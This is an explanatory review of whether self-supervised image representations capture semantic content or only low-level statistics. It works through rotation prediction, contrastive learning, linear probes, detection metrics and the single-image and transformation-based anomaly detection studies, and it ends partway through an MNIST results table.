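# Whether Self-Supervised Representations Capture Semantic Content or Only Low-Level Statistics

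## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on targets computed from the data itself, without human labels. For instance, a program rotates a photograph, and the network learns to identify the rotation. Researchers use these networks to detect anomalies, which are inputs that do not belong with the rest. They disagree about whether the networks learn what an image depicts or mainly its texture, colour and other local regularities.

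An anomaly detector trained only on photographs of dogs should give low scores to new dogs and high scores to everything else. It might then be shown a cat with short brown fur, lying on the kind of lawn that appears in many of the training photographs. The cat's coat matches those photographs, and so does the grass, which fills most of the frame. The cat differs from the dogs in the shape of its muzzle and ears, its slit pupils and the way these parts fit together, but these features occupy relatively few pixels. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example with cats as the normal class. Compared pixel by pixel, its white cat resembles a dog more than it resembles the other cats, so a detector that relied on surface resemblance would pick out the wrong animal.

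A classifier that relies on texture can perform well for a long time, which makes the problem hard to spot. *Detecting semantic anomalies* (Ahmed and Courville, 2019) describes a hypothetical dataset with only one kind of furry animal. A classifier can learn fur, ignore shape, and still do well on every test drawn from the same data, but it cannot then recognise a second furry animal with a different build as new. This kind of failure also matters in driving. In an example from *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a driving system should warn the driver and hand over control when an object appears that was never in its training data, which it can do only if it registers the object as unfamiliar.

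### Training without labels

A colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 12,288 numbers. A network transforms that list layer by layer. The vector that a given layer outputs is the network's representation of the image, and the individual numbers in it are its features. A detector built on top of the network receives only the representation, so it can't tell a photograph of a cat from one of a dog if both have the same features.

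The pretext task is the artificial task used to train the representation. Hojjati, Ho and Armanfard (2022) point out in their survey, *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, that this task is often unrelated to the job the network will eventually do. For example, researchers may train a network to identify how an image has been rotated, in the hope that it will learn features useful for other tasks.

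Two families of pretext task dominate the dispute. In transformation prediction, a program applies one of a fixed set of transformations to each image, and the network is trained to predict which one. *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations* (Golan and El-Yaniv, 2018) used 72 of them, all combinations of flips, shifts and rotations, so each training photograph yielded 72 labelled examples without manual labelling. A simpler version uses four rotations (0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees). It works because people mostly hold their cameras upright, so the usual orientation of photographs serves as a label.

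In contrastive learning, a program makes two altered copies of one image, and training pulls their representations together while pushing the representations of different images apart. The random alterations, such as a crop, a flip or a change of colour, are called augmentations, and the network does not have to name them. Prediction tasks and contrastive learning therefore treat alterations in opposite ways. A network that predicts rotations must keep track of orientation, whereas training rewards a contrastive network whose copies differ in colour for giving both copies the same features, and so for disregarding colour.

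Researchers usually test what a representation contains with a linear probe. They freeze the network, feed it labelled images, and train a linear classifier to predict the labels from the network's features. Because the classifier can only weigh and add up the features, its accuracy mostly reflects the features themselves. That accuracy still has to be compared with what an untrained network achieves. In *A Critical Analysis of Self-Supervision*, Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019) probed a network with random weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, where guessing gets 10% right. Features from the first layer of this untrained network gave 57.8%, against 66.5% for a network trained with full labels. At the fourth layer the figures were 47.3% and 75.9%. A probe accuracy of 55% on CIFAR-10 is therefore not by itself evidence of learning, because random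 weights can do better.

### Grading a detector

A detector gives each input an anomaly score, with higher values meaning more anomalous. (Some authors, Golan and El-Yaniv among them, compute a normality score, which runs the other way.) To raise alarms one must also choose a threshold, and the right threshold depends on what a false alarm costs and what a miss costs. Researchers who want to compare detectors without settling that question look at the ranking alone. Suppose two detectors rank the same five photographs, two of cats and three of dogs, from most to least anomalous:

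| Rank | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | dog |
| 2 | dog | cat |
| 3 | dog | cat |
| 4 | cat | dog |
| 5 | dog | dog |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly ranks above a randomly chosen normal input. If two cats are the anomalies and three dogs are the normal inputs, there are six pairs. Under detector A, the first cat outranks all three dogs and the second outranks one, so the AUROC is four out of six, or 67%. Under detector B, each cat outranks two dogs, which also gives 67%. A detector that guesses at random scores 50% on average, whatever the mix of cats and dogs.

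Average precision separates the two. Go down the list, stop at each anomaly, and note the precision there, meaning the share of images so far that really are anomalies. In symbols,

average precision = Σₖ precisionₖ × (recallₖ − recallₖ₋₁),

where recall is the share of all anomalies found by step k. For detector A the precision is 1/1 at the first cat and 2/4 at the second, and each cat adds half of the recall, so the result is 75%. For detector B the precisions are 1/2 and 2/3, and the result is 58%. The measure rewards a detector for having anomalies at the very top of the list. Its chance level is not fixed. In a large test set it equals the share of anomalies, here 40%, though with as few as five images luck raises the average over all possible orderings to 59%. In Ahmed and Courville's tests on groups of related ImageNet categories, chance runs from 8.33% for a group of twelve hound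 breeds to 16.67% for a group of six spiders, so a figure that looks dismal may be well above guessing.

Which measure to trust depends on how rare the anomalies are. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 normal images and 10 anomalies, and a detector ranks every anomaly above 950 of the normal images but below the other 50. The AUROC is 95%, but catching all ten anomalies means checking 60 images, 50 of them false alarms. Ahmed and Courville left AUROC out of their study for this reason. Ruff and colleagues advise reporting both measures unless the application clearly favours one.

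The example of the dogs and the cat comes from a real experiment. Golan and El-Yaniv shrank 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs to 64 by 64 pixels, trained a detector on dogs alone and tested it on both animals. It reached an AUROC of 89.2%, while the best competing method reached 56.1%. A one-class support vector machine, an older technique that draws a boundary around the normal data, got 53.0% from the raw pixels, barely above the 50% expected by chance, even though the experimenters had tuned its settings using the test labels. The trained network therefore supplied something that separates cats from dogs, but we can't tell from the AUROC whether it was the muzzle or the coat.

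### Semantic and sensory anomalies

Low-level statistics are regularities of pixels or small patches, such as colour, edges, texture, noise and traces of image compression. Semantic content is what the image depicts at the level that matters for the task, usually the kind of object. The same distinction applies to anomalies. A dog among cats is a semantic anomaly, whereas a cut in the weave of a carpet is a sensory one, because the picture still shows the same carpet and only its surface has changed.

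Yang and colleagues define this distinction in terms of probability. Let X be the image and Y its category. In a sensory anomaly, the distribution of X changes but that of Y does not. In a semantic anomaly, the distribution of Y changes, which they note naturally changes X as well. This causes much of the difficulty discussed below, because images of a new kind of object nearly always differ from the old ones in colour or texture, and a detector can catch a semantic anomaly from those differences alone. Ruling this out would require, for example, images of cats that match the images of dogs in everything except category, and datasets seldom include them.

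A related term, out-of-distribution detection, means deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. It is used most often when the system is a classifier with several known classes. Some authors also distinguish anomalies from outliers and novelties. If cats are the normal class, a dog is an anomaly, a cat of the rare LaPerm breed is an outlier, and a newly bred kind of cat is a novelty. Ruff and colleagues note this distinction but do not use it, because the methods for finding all three are essentially the same.

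What counts as semantic depends on the task, not on the image alone. Ahmed and Courville give the example of a kitchen with a bed in the middle. If the task is to judge scenes, the bed is a clear anomaly. If the task is to name objects, it is an ordinary bed, and a system that became less confident in identifying it because of the kitchen would be biased. *CAVE*, a 2025 study of commonsense anomalies in visual scenes, deals with the first kind of task. It defines an anomaly as a situation that breaks an established pattern or expectation, not simply as a statistical rarity. Context can also change while a system is running, but according to *Out of Context* (2026), most detection methods tacitly assume that the conditions defining normal behaviour stay as they were in training.

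Texture, too, can count as semantic content or as a low-level statistic, depending on the task. A cut in the weave is noise when a program is sorting carpets from curtains, but it is the relevant signal when a program is inspecting carpets for damage.

In the dispute over self-supervised learning, the context is usually object naming, and the standard semantic anomaly is an unseen category. But a self-supervised network is not told the context. Nothing in a set of unlabelled kitchen photographs, for example, indicates whether the room or the furniture is what matters. The choice of pretext task and augmentations has to supply the context instead, and it may do so badly.

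### The question as the review left it

Near the end of their review, Ruff and colleagues listed an open problem: to what extent can self-supervision help a network learn semantic representations? They cited evidence on both sides and wrote that the "research question remains to be answered". Ahmed and Courville had reported that adding a self-supervised task improves the detection of semantic anomalies. Asano and colleagues had reported that self-supervision works as well as labels for a network's early, low-level layers but less well for its deeper ones.

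One reason it was hard to answer is that the two studies did not measure the same thing. Ahmed and Courville measured how well a detector ranks anomalies, Asano and colleagues how well a linear probe reads categories off each layer. To say that self-supervised representations "capture semantic content" can mean at least three things:

1. The features contain semantic information. Someone with labels could read the kind of object from them.
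2. The anomaly score uses that information. The cat scores high because of what makes it a cat.
3. The pretext task required it. The network could not have solved the task without learning something about objects.

People slide from one of these to another, often within a paragraph, and the evidence for one is frequently no evidence for the next.

Containing and using come apart in an experiment by Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Their networks had learned from labels, not from a pretext task, but the reasoning applies to features of any origin. They took four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and scored unfamiliar images by Mahalanobis distance. For a feature vector z, and for training features with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the square of this distance is

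(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

It measures how far z lies from the centre of the normal data, giving more weight to deviations in directions where normal data hardly vary. Li and colleagues computed one mean per class and used the distance to the nearest. For comparison, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. They treated the oracle's failures to separate the two as information missing from the features, and cases where only the distance failed as information that was present but unused.

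The distance score left much of the useful information in the features unused. Keeping only the feature directions most useful for a given set of anomalies raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, because the other directions had been obscuring the signal. This is hard to fix because the useful directions depend on the anomalies. Those that helped with one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on two others, so someone who builds a detector from normal data alone cannot know which to keep. A poor detection score is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned nothing about objects.

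Sometimes the representation really does lack the information. Li and colleagues also trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The distance score reached an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than chance, because the features of dogs and cats largely overlapped. The network had not needed to learn the differences between cats and dogs to tell cats from trucks.

A detector can score highly without responding to the defects it is meant to find. Ruff and colleagues compared nine detectors on photographs of wood, some of it stained or perforated. Kernel density estimation, a classical method that compares raw pixels and computes no higher-level features, scored best, with an AUROC of 94.7%. When they traced which pixels drove its score, they found that it was responding not to the stain but to the vertical grain of the wood, which happened to correlate with the defects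 in that test set. After they changed the method to respond less to the grain, the AUROC fell to 87%, which they considered more realistic. The 89.2% for dogs and cats is open to the same doubt until someone checks which features produced it.

The claim about the pretext task requires the most evidence, and good results from a probe or a detector are not enough to establish it. A network's architecture may produce useful features without any training. In *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?*, Yi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a detector from untrained convolutional layers with random weights and scored images by their Mahalanobis distance from normal examples. It reached a mean AUROC of 90.4% across 27 categories of industrial images. These are mostly sensory anomalies, and the result does not carry over to telling cats from dogs. But if a self-supervised detector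 reaches 90% on factory defects, we can't credit its pretext task until someone has tested the untrained version.

A pretext task may also have an easier solution than its designer intended. If the sky is at the top of most photographs, a network can infer an image's rotation from a patch of blue along one edge, without recognizing any objects. Such a cue is called a shortcut because it lets the network solve the training task without the understanding that the task was meant to require. The network may still learn something about objects, but the task did not force it to, so there is less reason to expect the same with another dataset, where the sky may be missing.

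## Do the two studies behind the dispute contradict each other?

The two studies do not directly contradict each other. Ahmed and Courville added a self-supervised task to a classifier trained with labels and found that it got better at detecting unfamiliar objects. Asano and colleagues trained networks without labels and found that one photograph could teach the early layers almost everything that a million photographs could. Both findings can be true because they concern different networks and different measurements, but each study has come to represent a broader claim than its experiments support.

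### Rotation as a second task

Ahmed and Courville wanted a classifier to learn how an animal's parts fit together so that it wouldn't rely on fur alone. Building such knowledge into a network by hand is laborious, so they instead trained the same network on a related task, hoping that features useful for one task would help with the other.

For CIFAR-10, they removed one of the ten categories, say cats, trained the network on labeled images from the other nine, and tested it on all ten. Every cat in the test set counted as an anomaly. They did this three times for each category. One test image in ten is an anomaly, so random guessing would give an average precision of about 10%.

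The network, a convolutional one with 28 layers, ended in two linear layers side by side. One named the object, the other named the rotation, and both worked from the same shared features. Training minimised the joint loss

L(θ) = L_object(θ) + λ · L_rotation(θ),

where θ stands for the shared weights, L_object penalises wrong object names, L_rotation penalises wrong rotations, and λ sets how much the rotation task counts. In practice the training alternated between the two terms. Ahmed and Courville chose λ by classification accuracy on the familiar categories, so the anomalies had no part in the tuning.

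Unlike ordinary data augmentation, the method sent rotated images only to the rotation layer. If the object layer also had to classify an upside-down dog as a dog, training would push it towards features that ignore orientation, while the rotation layer needs features that record it. The network could then learn separate features for each task, in which case the rotation task would do little to help the object task.

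To score a test image they used the classifier's own confidence. The network outputs a probability for each of the nine known categories, and the largest of these is the maximum softmax probability. A low maximum means that the network cannot place the image, so the anomaly score is

s(x) = −maxₖ p(k | x).

The table gives average precision in per cent for CIFAR-10, STL-10 (a similar ten-category set with larger pictures) and five groups of closely related ImageNet categories. The last two columns are for another auxiliary task, contrastive predictive coding (CPC). CPC needed so much computation that Ahmed and Courville ran it on a lighter network with its own baseline.

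| Data | Chance | Labels only | Labels + rotation | Lighter network, labels only | Lighter network, labels + CPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 40.2 | – | – |
| STL-10 | 10.0 | 21.1 | 24.4 | – | – |
| Hounds | 8.3 | 23.9 | 24.7 | 20.8 | 21.4 |
| Cars | 10.0 | 21.5 | 21.7 | 19.9 | 22.2 |
| Snakes | 11.1 | 18.6 | 20.2 | 18.2 | 18.8 |
| Spiders | 16.7 | 21.2 | 22.9 | 22.0 | 22.3 |
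| Fungi | 16.7 | 42.6 | 44.2 | 39.2 | 42.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the gain from rotation is 5.3 points and the standard deviation over the three runs is under half a point, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. Rotation also helps when the scoring rule is changed to ODIN, which flattens the probabilities and slightly perturbs the input before taking the maximum. With ODIN, average precision rose from 36.6% to 41.6%. Accuracy on the familiar categories rose as well, from 96.0% to 96.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.8% to 89.9% on STL-10.

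The gain is very uneven, though. With cats held out, average precision rose from 38.1% to 53.1%, and with frogs held out, it rose from 40.9% to 52.4%. These two categories account for half of the improvement over all ten. For ships, the average rose by one point, which is not a measurable gain given the spread of about three points between runs.

The rotation task helped less on the fine-grained groups. Five of the twelve hound breeds became harder to detect after it was added, including the Weimaraner (31.0% to 27.7%), and with ODIN the average over all hounds fell from 25.9% to 25.7%. A likely reason is that a network can work out which way up a dog is without learning to tell breeds apart, since beagles and basset hounds both have their heads above their legs. Ahmed and Courville did not test this explanation.

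Contrastive predictive coding instead cuts an image into patches, encodes each one, and trains the network to predict a patch's code from the codes of the patches above it, by picking the right code out of a set of wrong ones. Ahmed and Courville drew the wrong codes from the same image. The largest gains were on fungi (2.9 points) and cars (2.3 points), and rotation had added almost nothing on cars. On spiders, the effect depended on the scoring rule, with a gain of 0.3 points under maximum softmax probability and a loss of 0.7 under ODIN. Classification accuracy rose in all five groups. So rotation is not the only task that helps, but the benefit is small on these groups, and which task helps seems to depend on the objects.

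Ahmed and Courville ran a control to check whether anything that makes a classifier more accurate also makes it a better detector. If so, rotation would have no special connection with semantic content. They blanked out a 16-by-16-pixel square at a random position near the middle of each CIFAR-10 training image. Accuracy rose from 96.03% to 96.27%, while average precision fell from 34.92% to 34.41%. They concluded that masking may improve accuracy but make the representation less semantic.

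The half-point fall is weak evidence for this. The standard deviations are 0.41 and 0.74, so the fall lies within the noise, and it is safer to conclude that accuracy can rise without detection improving. Masking is also a poor match for the rotation task, since it raised accuracy by 0.24 points and rotation raised it by 0.80. A better control would have been a task about as demanding as rotation that clearly needs no knowledge of objects.

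The experiment shows that the anomaly score uses something the rotation task supplied, but not what that is. Pixel colours alone can't explain the result, because a simple statistical model of pixel values, which does well on several standard benchmarks, averaged only 11.17% when Ahmed and Courville tested it on their held-out categories. But a network might still recognise cats by a texture that it learned to encode only because of the rotation task. Ahmed and Courville treated better detection as an indirect sign of more semantic features and did not examine the features themselves.

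### One photograph, cut into a million pieces

Asano and colleagues wanted to know how much a self-supervised method gains from having many images. They kept the size of the training set fixed and varied only how many distinct pictures went into it. The training sets ranged from the 1,281,167 photographs of ImageNet to a set of the same size made entirely from one picture.

The single picture went through a severe version of ordinary augmentation. A program tilted it by up to 35 degrees and cut out a patch as small as a thousandth of its area. The program mirrored half of the patches, varied their brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and enlarged them to the network's input size. The main picture was a crowded city photograph of 2,560 by 1,920 pixels, so the smallest patches were about 70 pixels across. The comparison pictures were a small drawing of animals and a scene with large areas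 of sky and sea.

Asano and colleagues tried three methods that have little in common. BiGAN trains one network to generate images and another to tell them from real ones, together with an encoder that learns to map images back to the generator's inputs. RotNet predicts how an image has been rotated. DeepCluster sorts the network's features into 10,000 clusters, trains the network to predict each image's cluster, and repeats both steps. They used all three methods to train AlexNet, an older design with five convolutional layers, which the study labels conv1 to conv5. After training, they fitted a linear probe to each layer, with the 1,000 ImageNet categories as labels.

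For RotNet the probes had these accuracies, in per cent:

| Training data | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 14.1 |
| One photograph | 19.9 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 27.6 | 21.9 |
| 10 images | 19.6 | 30.7 | 32.6 | 28.9 | 22.6 |
| 1,000 images | 21.0 | 33.5 | 36.5 | 34.0 | 29.4 |
| 1,281,167 images | 18.8 | 31.7 | 38.7 | 38.2 | 36.5 |
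| 1,281,167 images with labels | 19.3 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 48.3 | 50.5 |

At conv1, training on the single photograph does slightly better than training on the full collection (19.9% against 18.8%), and at conv2 it does slightly worse (30.2% against 31.7%). At conv5 it does much worse (21.9% against 36.5%), while training with labels reaches 50.5%. The other methods show the same pattern. After training on the city photograph, BiGAN's conv5 features reached 16.0%, hardly better than random weights, though its first three layers beat those of a BiGAN trained on all of ImageNet.

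Asano and colleagues wrote in their abstract that one image can teach the first few layers as well as millions of images and manual labels. This is right for conv1. For conv2, one image does as well as millions of unlabelled images but not as well as labels, with the best single-image network reaching 31.5% against 36.3% for labels. In another experiment, they froze the first two layers after single-image training and trained the rest of the network with labels. These networks also did worse than one trained with labels throughout, reaching between 49.5% and 52.5%, depending on the method, against 59.4%.

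Most of what the network learned from the single picture came from cropping and resizing it. Asano and colleagues tested the augmentations separately in a smaller experiment. They trained a generative network on the animal drawing, then evaluated it with linear probes on CIFAR-10. Without augmentation, the training set was 50,000 copies of the picture, and the first layer scored 57.9%, about the same as random weights (57.8%). Random rescaling alone raised the score to 67.9%, above the 66.5% from training with labels. Edges and blobs appear at every scale in any reasonably busy picture, so a network can learn to detect them from one such picture shown at many scales.

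### How a single photograph can teach "up"

RotNet learned useful features from patches of the city photograph, even though most of them can hardly contain a whole object. This needs explaining because the case for rotation as a pretext task is that one cannot tell which way up a thing is without some idea of what it is. The survey *Visual Anomaly Detection for Images* (2021) treats it as obvious that colour and texture are not enough to predict a rotation, and that a network that predicts rotations must therefore have learned shape and position as well.

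Asano and colleagues suggest that the cue is the direction of light. In a street, most light comes from above, so it brightens the top of a ledge or an awning and leaves the underside in shadow. This difference is visible even in a patch too small to show what the ledge belongs to. A network could learn that the bright side of an edge usually faces up, and use that to identify the rotation. The random tilt of up to 35 degrees does not remove the cue, because it is less than half a quarter turn.

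Their evidence is that RotNet did between 1.7 and 2.7 points worse, depending on the layer, on the animal drawing, where one would not expect consistent light and shade. But the drawing is also a much smaller picture, and DeepCluster, which doesn't need to know which way is up, lost as much as 1.4 points on it too. That leaves one or two points that lighting might explain. Lighting is a plausible explanation, but the study did not test it directly. Asano and colleagues did not report how often RotNet correctly identified a patch's rotation, and they did not flatten the shading in the photograph to see whether performance dropped.

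Even so, the result weakens the argument that a network must have learned about objects if it predicts rotations well. Patches from one street image gave rotation training enough cues to produce conv2 features nearly as good as those from a million photographs.

### What the layers say about "low-level"

In the review that posed the question, Ruff and colleagues cited the single-image study as evidence that self-supervision "mainly improves" features for low-level statistics. The numbers support this in some comparisons but not in others.

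Self-supervision comes closest to matching labels in the early layers. At conv1, RotNet trained on all of ImageNet improves accuracy over random weights by 7.2 points, which is 94% of the 7.7-point improvement from labels. At conv5 it improves accuracy by 22.4 points, which is 62% of the 36.4-point improvement from labels. Self-supervision therefore improves on random weights most in the deep layers, which is the opposite of what "mainly low-level" implies.

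The number of images matters here too. By the same calculation, the single photograph can account for all of RotNet's improvement at conv1, 90% at conv2, 63% at conv3, 52% at conv4 and 35% at conv5. If one photograph contains all the simple regularities of edges and colours, the remaining 65% at conv5 must come from something that the photograph lacks. That could be objects, a wider range of textures, or the habits of photographers, who tend to put the sky at the top. The probe cannot distinguish between these, but the deeper layers plainly learn something from additional images.

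Asano and colleagues doubted that more data would close the gap with supervised training, and the trend for RotNet supports their doubt. Increasing the training set from one image to a thousand raised conv5 accuracy by 7.5 points, and increasing it to 1.28 million added another 7.1. At that rate, matching supervised training would take about a million times as many images as the full 1.28 million.

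However, 50.5% is a high standard for RotNet, because the labelled network trained on the same categories that the probe tests, whereas RotNet trained on a different task. *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019) reports results for the same architecture, AlexNet. A network trained with scene labels, such as kitchens and beaches, had a conv5 accuracy of 37.3% on the ImageNet categories, compared with 49.6% for one trained with ImageNet labels. Asano and colleagues warn that procedures for fitting probes differ enough between publications to shift results by a few points. Still, 37.3% is close to RotNet's 36.5%, and a network that can name scenes has learned more than low-level statistics. Much of the gap at conv5 may therefore reflect which categories the network trained on rather than whether it learned about content.

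A layer's depth also does not establish that it captures meaning. AlexNet's conv1 has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels. Filters that small can respond only to edges, colours or scraps of texture, so conv1 is low-level however the network is trained. But conv5 is not necessarily semantic. Its units combine information from a much larger part of the image, yet a unit may still respond to leopard spots whether or not they are on a leopard.

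Asano and colleagues looked for such cases in a BiGAN trained on one city photograph, by finding the images that most activate individual units. They found edges in the first layer and textures such as grids and leopard skin in later layers, but no unit that specialised in an object such as a dog's face. They took this as confirmation that the network extracts patterns and no semantic information. However, the training photograph contained no dog's face to learn from, so the inspection shows little about networks trained on a million photographs. Asano and colleagues also note that even networks trained with ImageNet labels rely heavily on texture, so high accuracy at conv5 does not prove that the features are semantic.

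*Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning* (2019), a later paper by the same researchers, concentrates on conv2 to conv5 of AlexNet because these layers are more sensitive to the quality of the learning algorithm. Perhaps the most useful way to read the single-image result is that a good score at conv1 is so easy to get that it is little evidence of how good the method is.

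### What else one image can teach

Follow-up work has made the single image look both more and less capable. Asano and Saeed (2021), in *The Augmented Image Prior*, again trained networks on patches of one picture, but replaced the pretext task with a teacher. The teacher was a network trained on ImageNet with labels. For each patch it gave a probability for each of the 1,000 categories, and a student network, which started from random weights, learned to give the same probabilities. Training minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

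L = Σ_c p_teacher(c) · log( p_teacher(c) / p_student(c) ).

The patches show bits of wall and signage, so most of the teacher's predictions don't match what is in them. It might give a patch a small probability of being a slide rule and a slightly smaller one of being a nail. The student still reached 69.0% accuracy on real ImageNet photographs, half a percentage point below its teacher, though it had seen almost none of the categories in training. It also developed a unit that responds to pandas. A student trained on patches of random noise stayed at 0.1%, which is chance.

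So the patches of one street image are varied enough to transfer semantic knowledge from one network to another, provided that the training targets contain it. To see how much depends on the targets, Asano and Saeed also trained a network on the same patches with MoCo v2, a contrastive method. Its linear probe reached 28.5% on ImageNet, against 68.8% for a student of the same architecture. This suggests that the deep layers in the 2019 experiments were weak less because the patches lacked variety than because the pretext tasks provided no information about categories.

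The older finding that a million images add little to one does not carry over to MoCo, a contrastive method that learns to tell each image apart from all the others. Asano and colleagues had not tested this kind of contrastive learning. *Improved Baselines with Momentum Contrastive Learning* (2020) reports that MoCo v2 reached 67.5% when trained on all of ImageNet for the same number of passes. That is 39 points more than it got from one picture, while RotNet on AlexNet gained at most 14.6 points from the same change of data. The method may not account for the whole difference, because MoCo used a ResNet-50, which is deeper and more capable than AlexNet.

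A long video falls between one photograph and a million. In *Is ImageNet worth 1 video?* (2023), Venkataramanan, Rizve and colleagues trained networks on about 200,000 frames from a single walk through Venice. The ImageNet probe reached 26.3% with the contrastive method SimCLR and 33.8% with DINO, which trains a network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself. It reached 45.4% with their own method, DoRA, which follows several objects from frame to frame and trains the network to give a tracked object the same representation as the whole scene around it.

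Training on ten videos instead of one made no difference to DoRA's accuracy (45.3%), but tracking did. When Venkataramanan and colleagues replaced the object-shaped masks with random blocks, accuracy dropped from 44.5% to 29.9%. The frames were the same in both runs, so the extra 15 points or so came from information about which pixels belong together. Unlike the direction of a shadow, that information is about objects, and no human label supplied it.

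At the other extreme, *Scaling Backwards* (2024) describes pre-training networks on slight variations of a single fractal, a computer-generated shape that depicts nothing. These networks did about as well on later tasks as networks pre-trained on much larger synthetic collections. Such results concern networks that are later trained with labels, so they show that a good starting point need not involve objects, but not that the network learned anything about objects from the fractal.

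The deep-layer gap has changed since 2019. In *Fast-MoCo* (2022), a ResNet-50 trained without labels reached 75.5%, close to the 76.2% reached with labels. But in the *ViTAMINS* (2026) comparison, a network trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images still reached only 68.0%, against 81.8% with labels.

### Can both results hold?

The classifier in Ahmed and Courville's experiments had labels for nine categories, so their result concerns what rotation adds to labels and cannot show that a network trained on rotation alone would detect the cat. Asano and colleagues did train on rotation alone, but they did not test anomaly detection. Their probe needed more than a million labelled images to learn 1,000 categories. A detector has no such labels, but its task is easier in one respect, because it only has to separate the unfamiliar object from the familiar ones, not name it. Golan and El-Yaniv's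 detector separated cats from dogs fairly well without any labels, and features that support 36.5% accuracy over 1,000 categories might be good enough for that.

Rotation prediction could be a worse training signal than labels and still improve a labelled classifier. Training on labels for nine categories favors only the features that distinguish those nine. If fur and a rough outline are enough to separate dogs from trucks and frogs, the network doesn't have to encode where the ears are. Rotation prediction encourages it to encode their position, since ears are usually at the top. The resulting features may be poor for naming objects in general but still include those that training on labels left out. On this account, both studies are right and self-supervision contributes some semantic content.

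A more modest explanation also fits these numbers. Rotation training might improve the classifier's edge and texture features, or simply keep it from fitting its training images too closely, and a cat might then stand out because the network detects fur more precisely. Ahmed and Courville did not probe their network layer by layer, so their results don't rule this out. Half of their gain on CIFAR-10 came from cats and frogs, which fits either explanation because both animals have a distinctive shape and a distinctive surface.

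Neither team ran the experiment that would connect their results, although they already had everything it required. It would train the classifier on nine labelled categories as before, but use only patches of the city photograph for the rotation task. If average precision still rose by five points, the improvement could not depend on seeing CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles at different orientations, and the low-level account would be much stronger. If the improvement disappeared, the light and shade in a street scene could hardly explain why the cat had stood out.

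## How does predicting transformations reveal an unfamiliar object?

Ahmed and Courville's classifier learned to predict rotations as well as labels, but Golan and El-Yaniv's detector has no labels and learns only to predict transformations. Its network trains on photographs of a single class, say dogs, and learns to identify which transformation a program has applied to each one. At test time, the program applies the same transformations to a new image. The detector classes the image as an anomaly if the network identifies these transformations less reliably than it does for dogs.

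In *Efficient Anomaly Detection Using Self-Supervised Multi-Cue Tasks*, Jézéquel, Vu and colleagues (2021) write that such detectors mainly assume the network will do relatively well on normal images and fail on anomalies. Training teaches the network to do well on normal images, but nothing ensures that it will fail on anomalies, because it never sees one during training.

### From 72 copies to one score

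The program first mirrors the image or leaves it alone. It then shifts the image by a quarter of its width to the left, to the right or not at all, and does the same vertically. Finally, it rotates the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. That makes 2 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 72 combinations. Golan and El-Yaniv also tried blurring, sharpening and adjusting the brightness curve, but these made detection worse, perhaps because they erase features the network needs.

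An ordinary classifier with 72 outputs learns to name the combination. For any image z, the classifier outputs a list y(z) of 72 probabilities. The simplest normality score for a test image x is

n̂(x) = (1/72) Σⱼ [y(Tⱼ(x))]ⱼ,

where Tⱼ(x) is the copy made with transformation j and [ ]ⱼ picks out the probability of the correct answer. The score is the network's average confidence in the truth. With only four rotations, a dog might get 0.95, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.93, for a score of 0.925, while a crab gets 0.6, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, for a score of 0.45.

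This score counts any uncertainty in the network's prediction as a sign of an anomaly, even when the normal class causes that uncertainty. Suppose the normal class is vases, which look the same in a mirror. The network can only split its probability evenly between "mirrored" and "not mirrored", so no vase can score well. A teapot has its spout on one side, so the network might happen to predict its transformation confidently and correctly, and the teapot would then score as more normal than any vase.

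The full score compares the network's answers with its usual answers for the normal class. For each transformation i, Golan and El-Yaniv collect the 72 probabilities that the network gives to the normal training images and fit a Dirichlet distribution to them, which is a standard distribution over lists of probabilities. It has one parameter αᵢⱼ for each possible answer j. Leaving out constants, the log-likelihood of a new image is

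n(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (αᵢⱼ − 1) · log [y(Tᵢ(x))]ⱼ.

In the vase example, with mirroring as the only transformation and both parameters equal to 20, a copy with the usual output of 0.5 and 0.5 contributes 19 × (log 0.5 + log 0.5) = −26.3. A teapot with a confident output of 0.9 and 0.1 contributes 19 × (log 0.9 + log 0.1) = −45.8, so it now looks less normal than a vase. Adding the contributions treats the copies as independent, which Golan and El-Yaniv concede is typically wrong.

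Golan and El-Yaniv (2018) describe the simple score as only slightly worse than the full one, which includes the Dirichlet step. Bergman and Hoshen (2020), in *Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General Data*, found a larger difference. Without the Dirichlet step, the mean AUROC fell from 86.0% to 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.5% to 79.8% on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing. A good part of the detector's success therefore comes from modelling how the network usually errs on normal images.

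### An "8", a "3" and a mirror

Golan and El-Yaniv used MNIST handwritten digits to show how the choice of transformation matters. In each experiment, a single digit was the normal class, and the network learned to tell untransformed images of that digit from transformed ones.

| Normal digit | Anomalous digit | Transformation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | horizontal flip | 0.646 |
| 3 | 8 | horizontal flip | 0.957 |
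| 8 | 3 | shift by 7 pixels | 0.919 |

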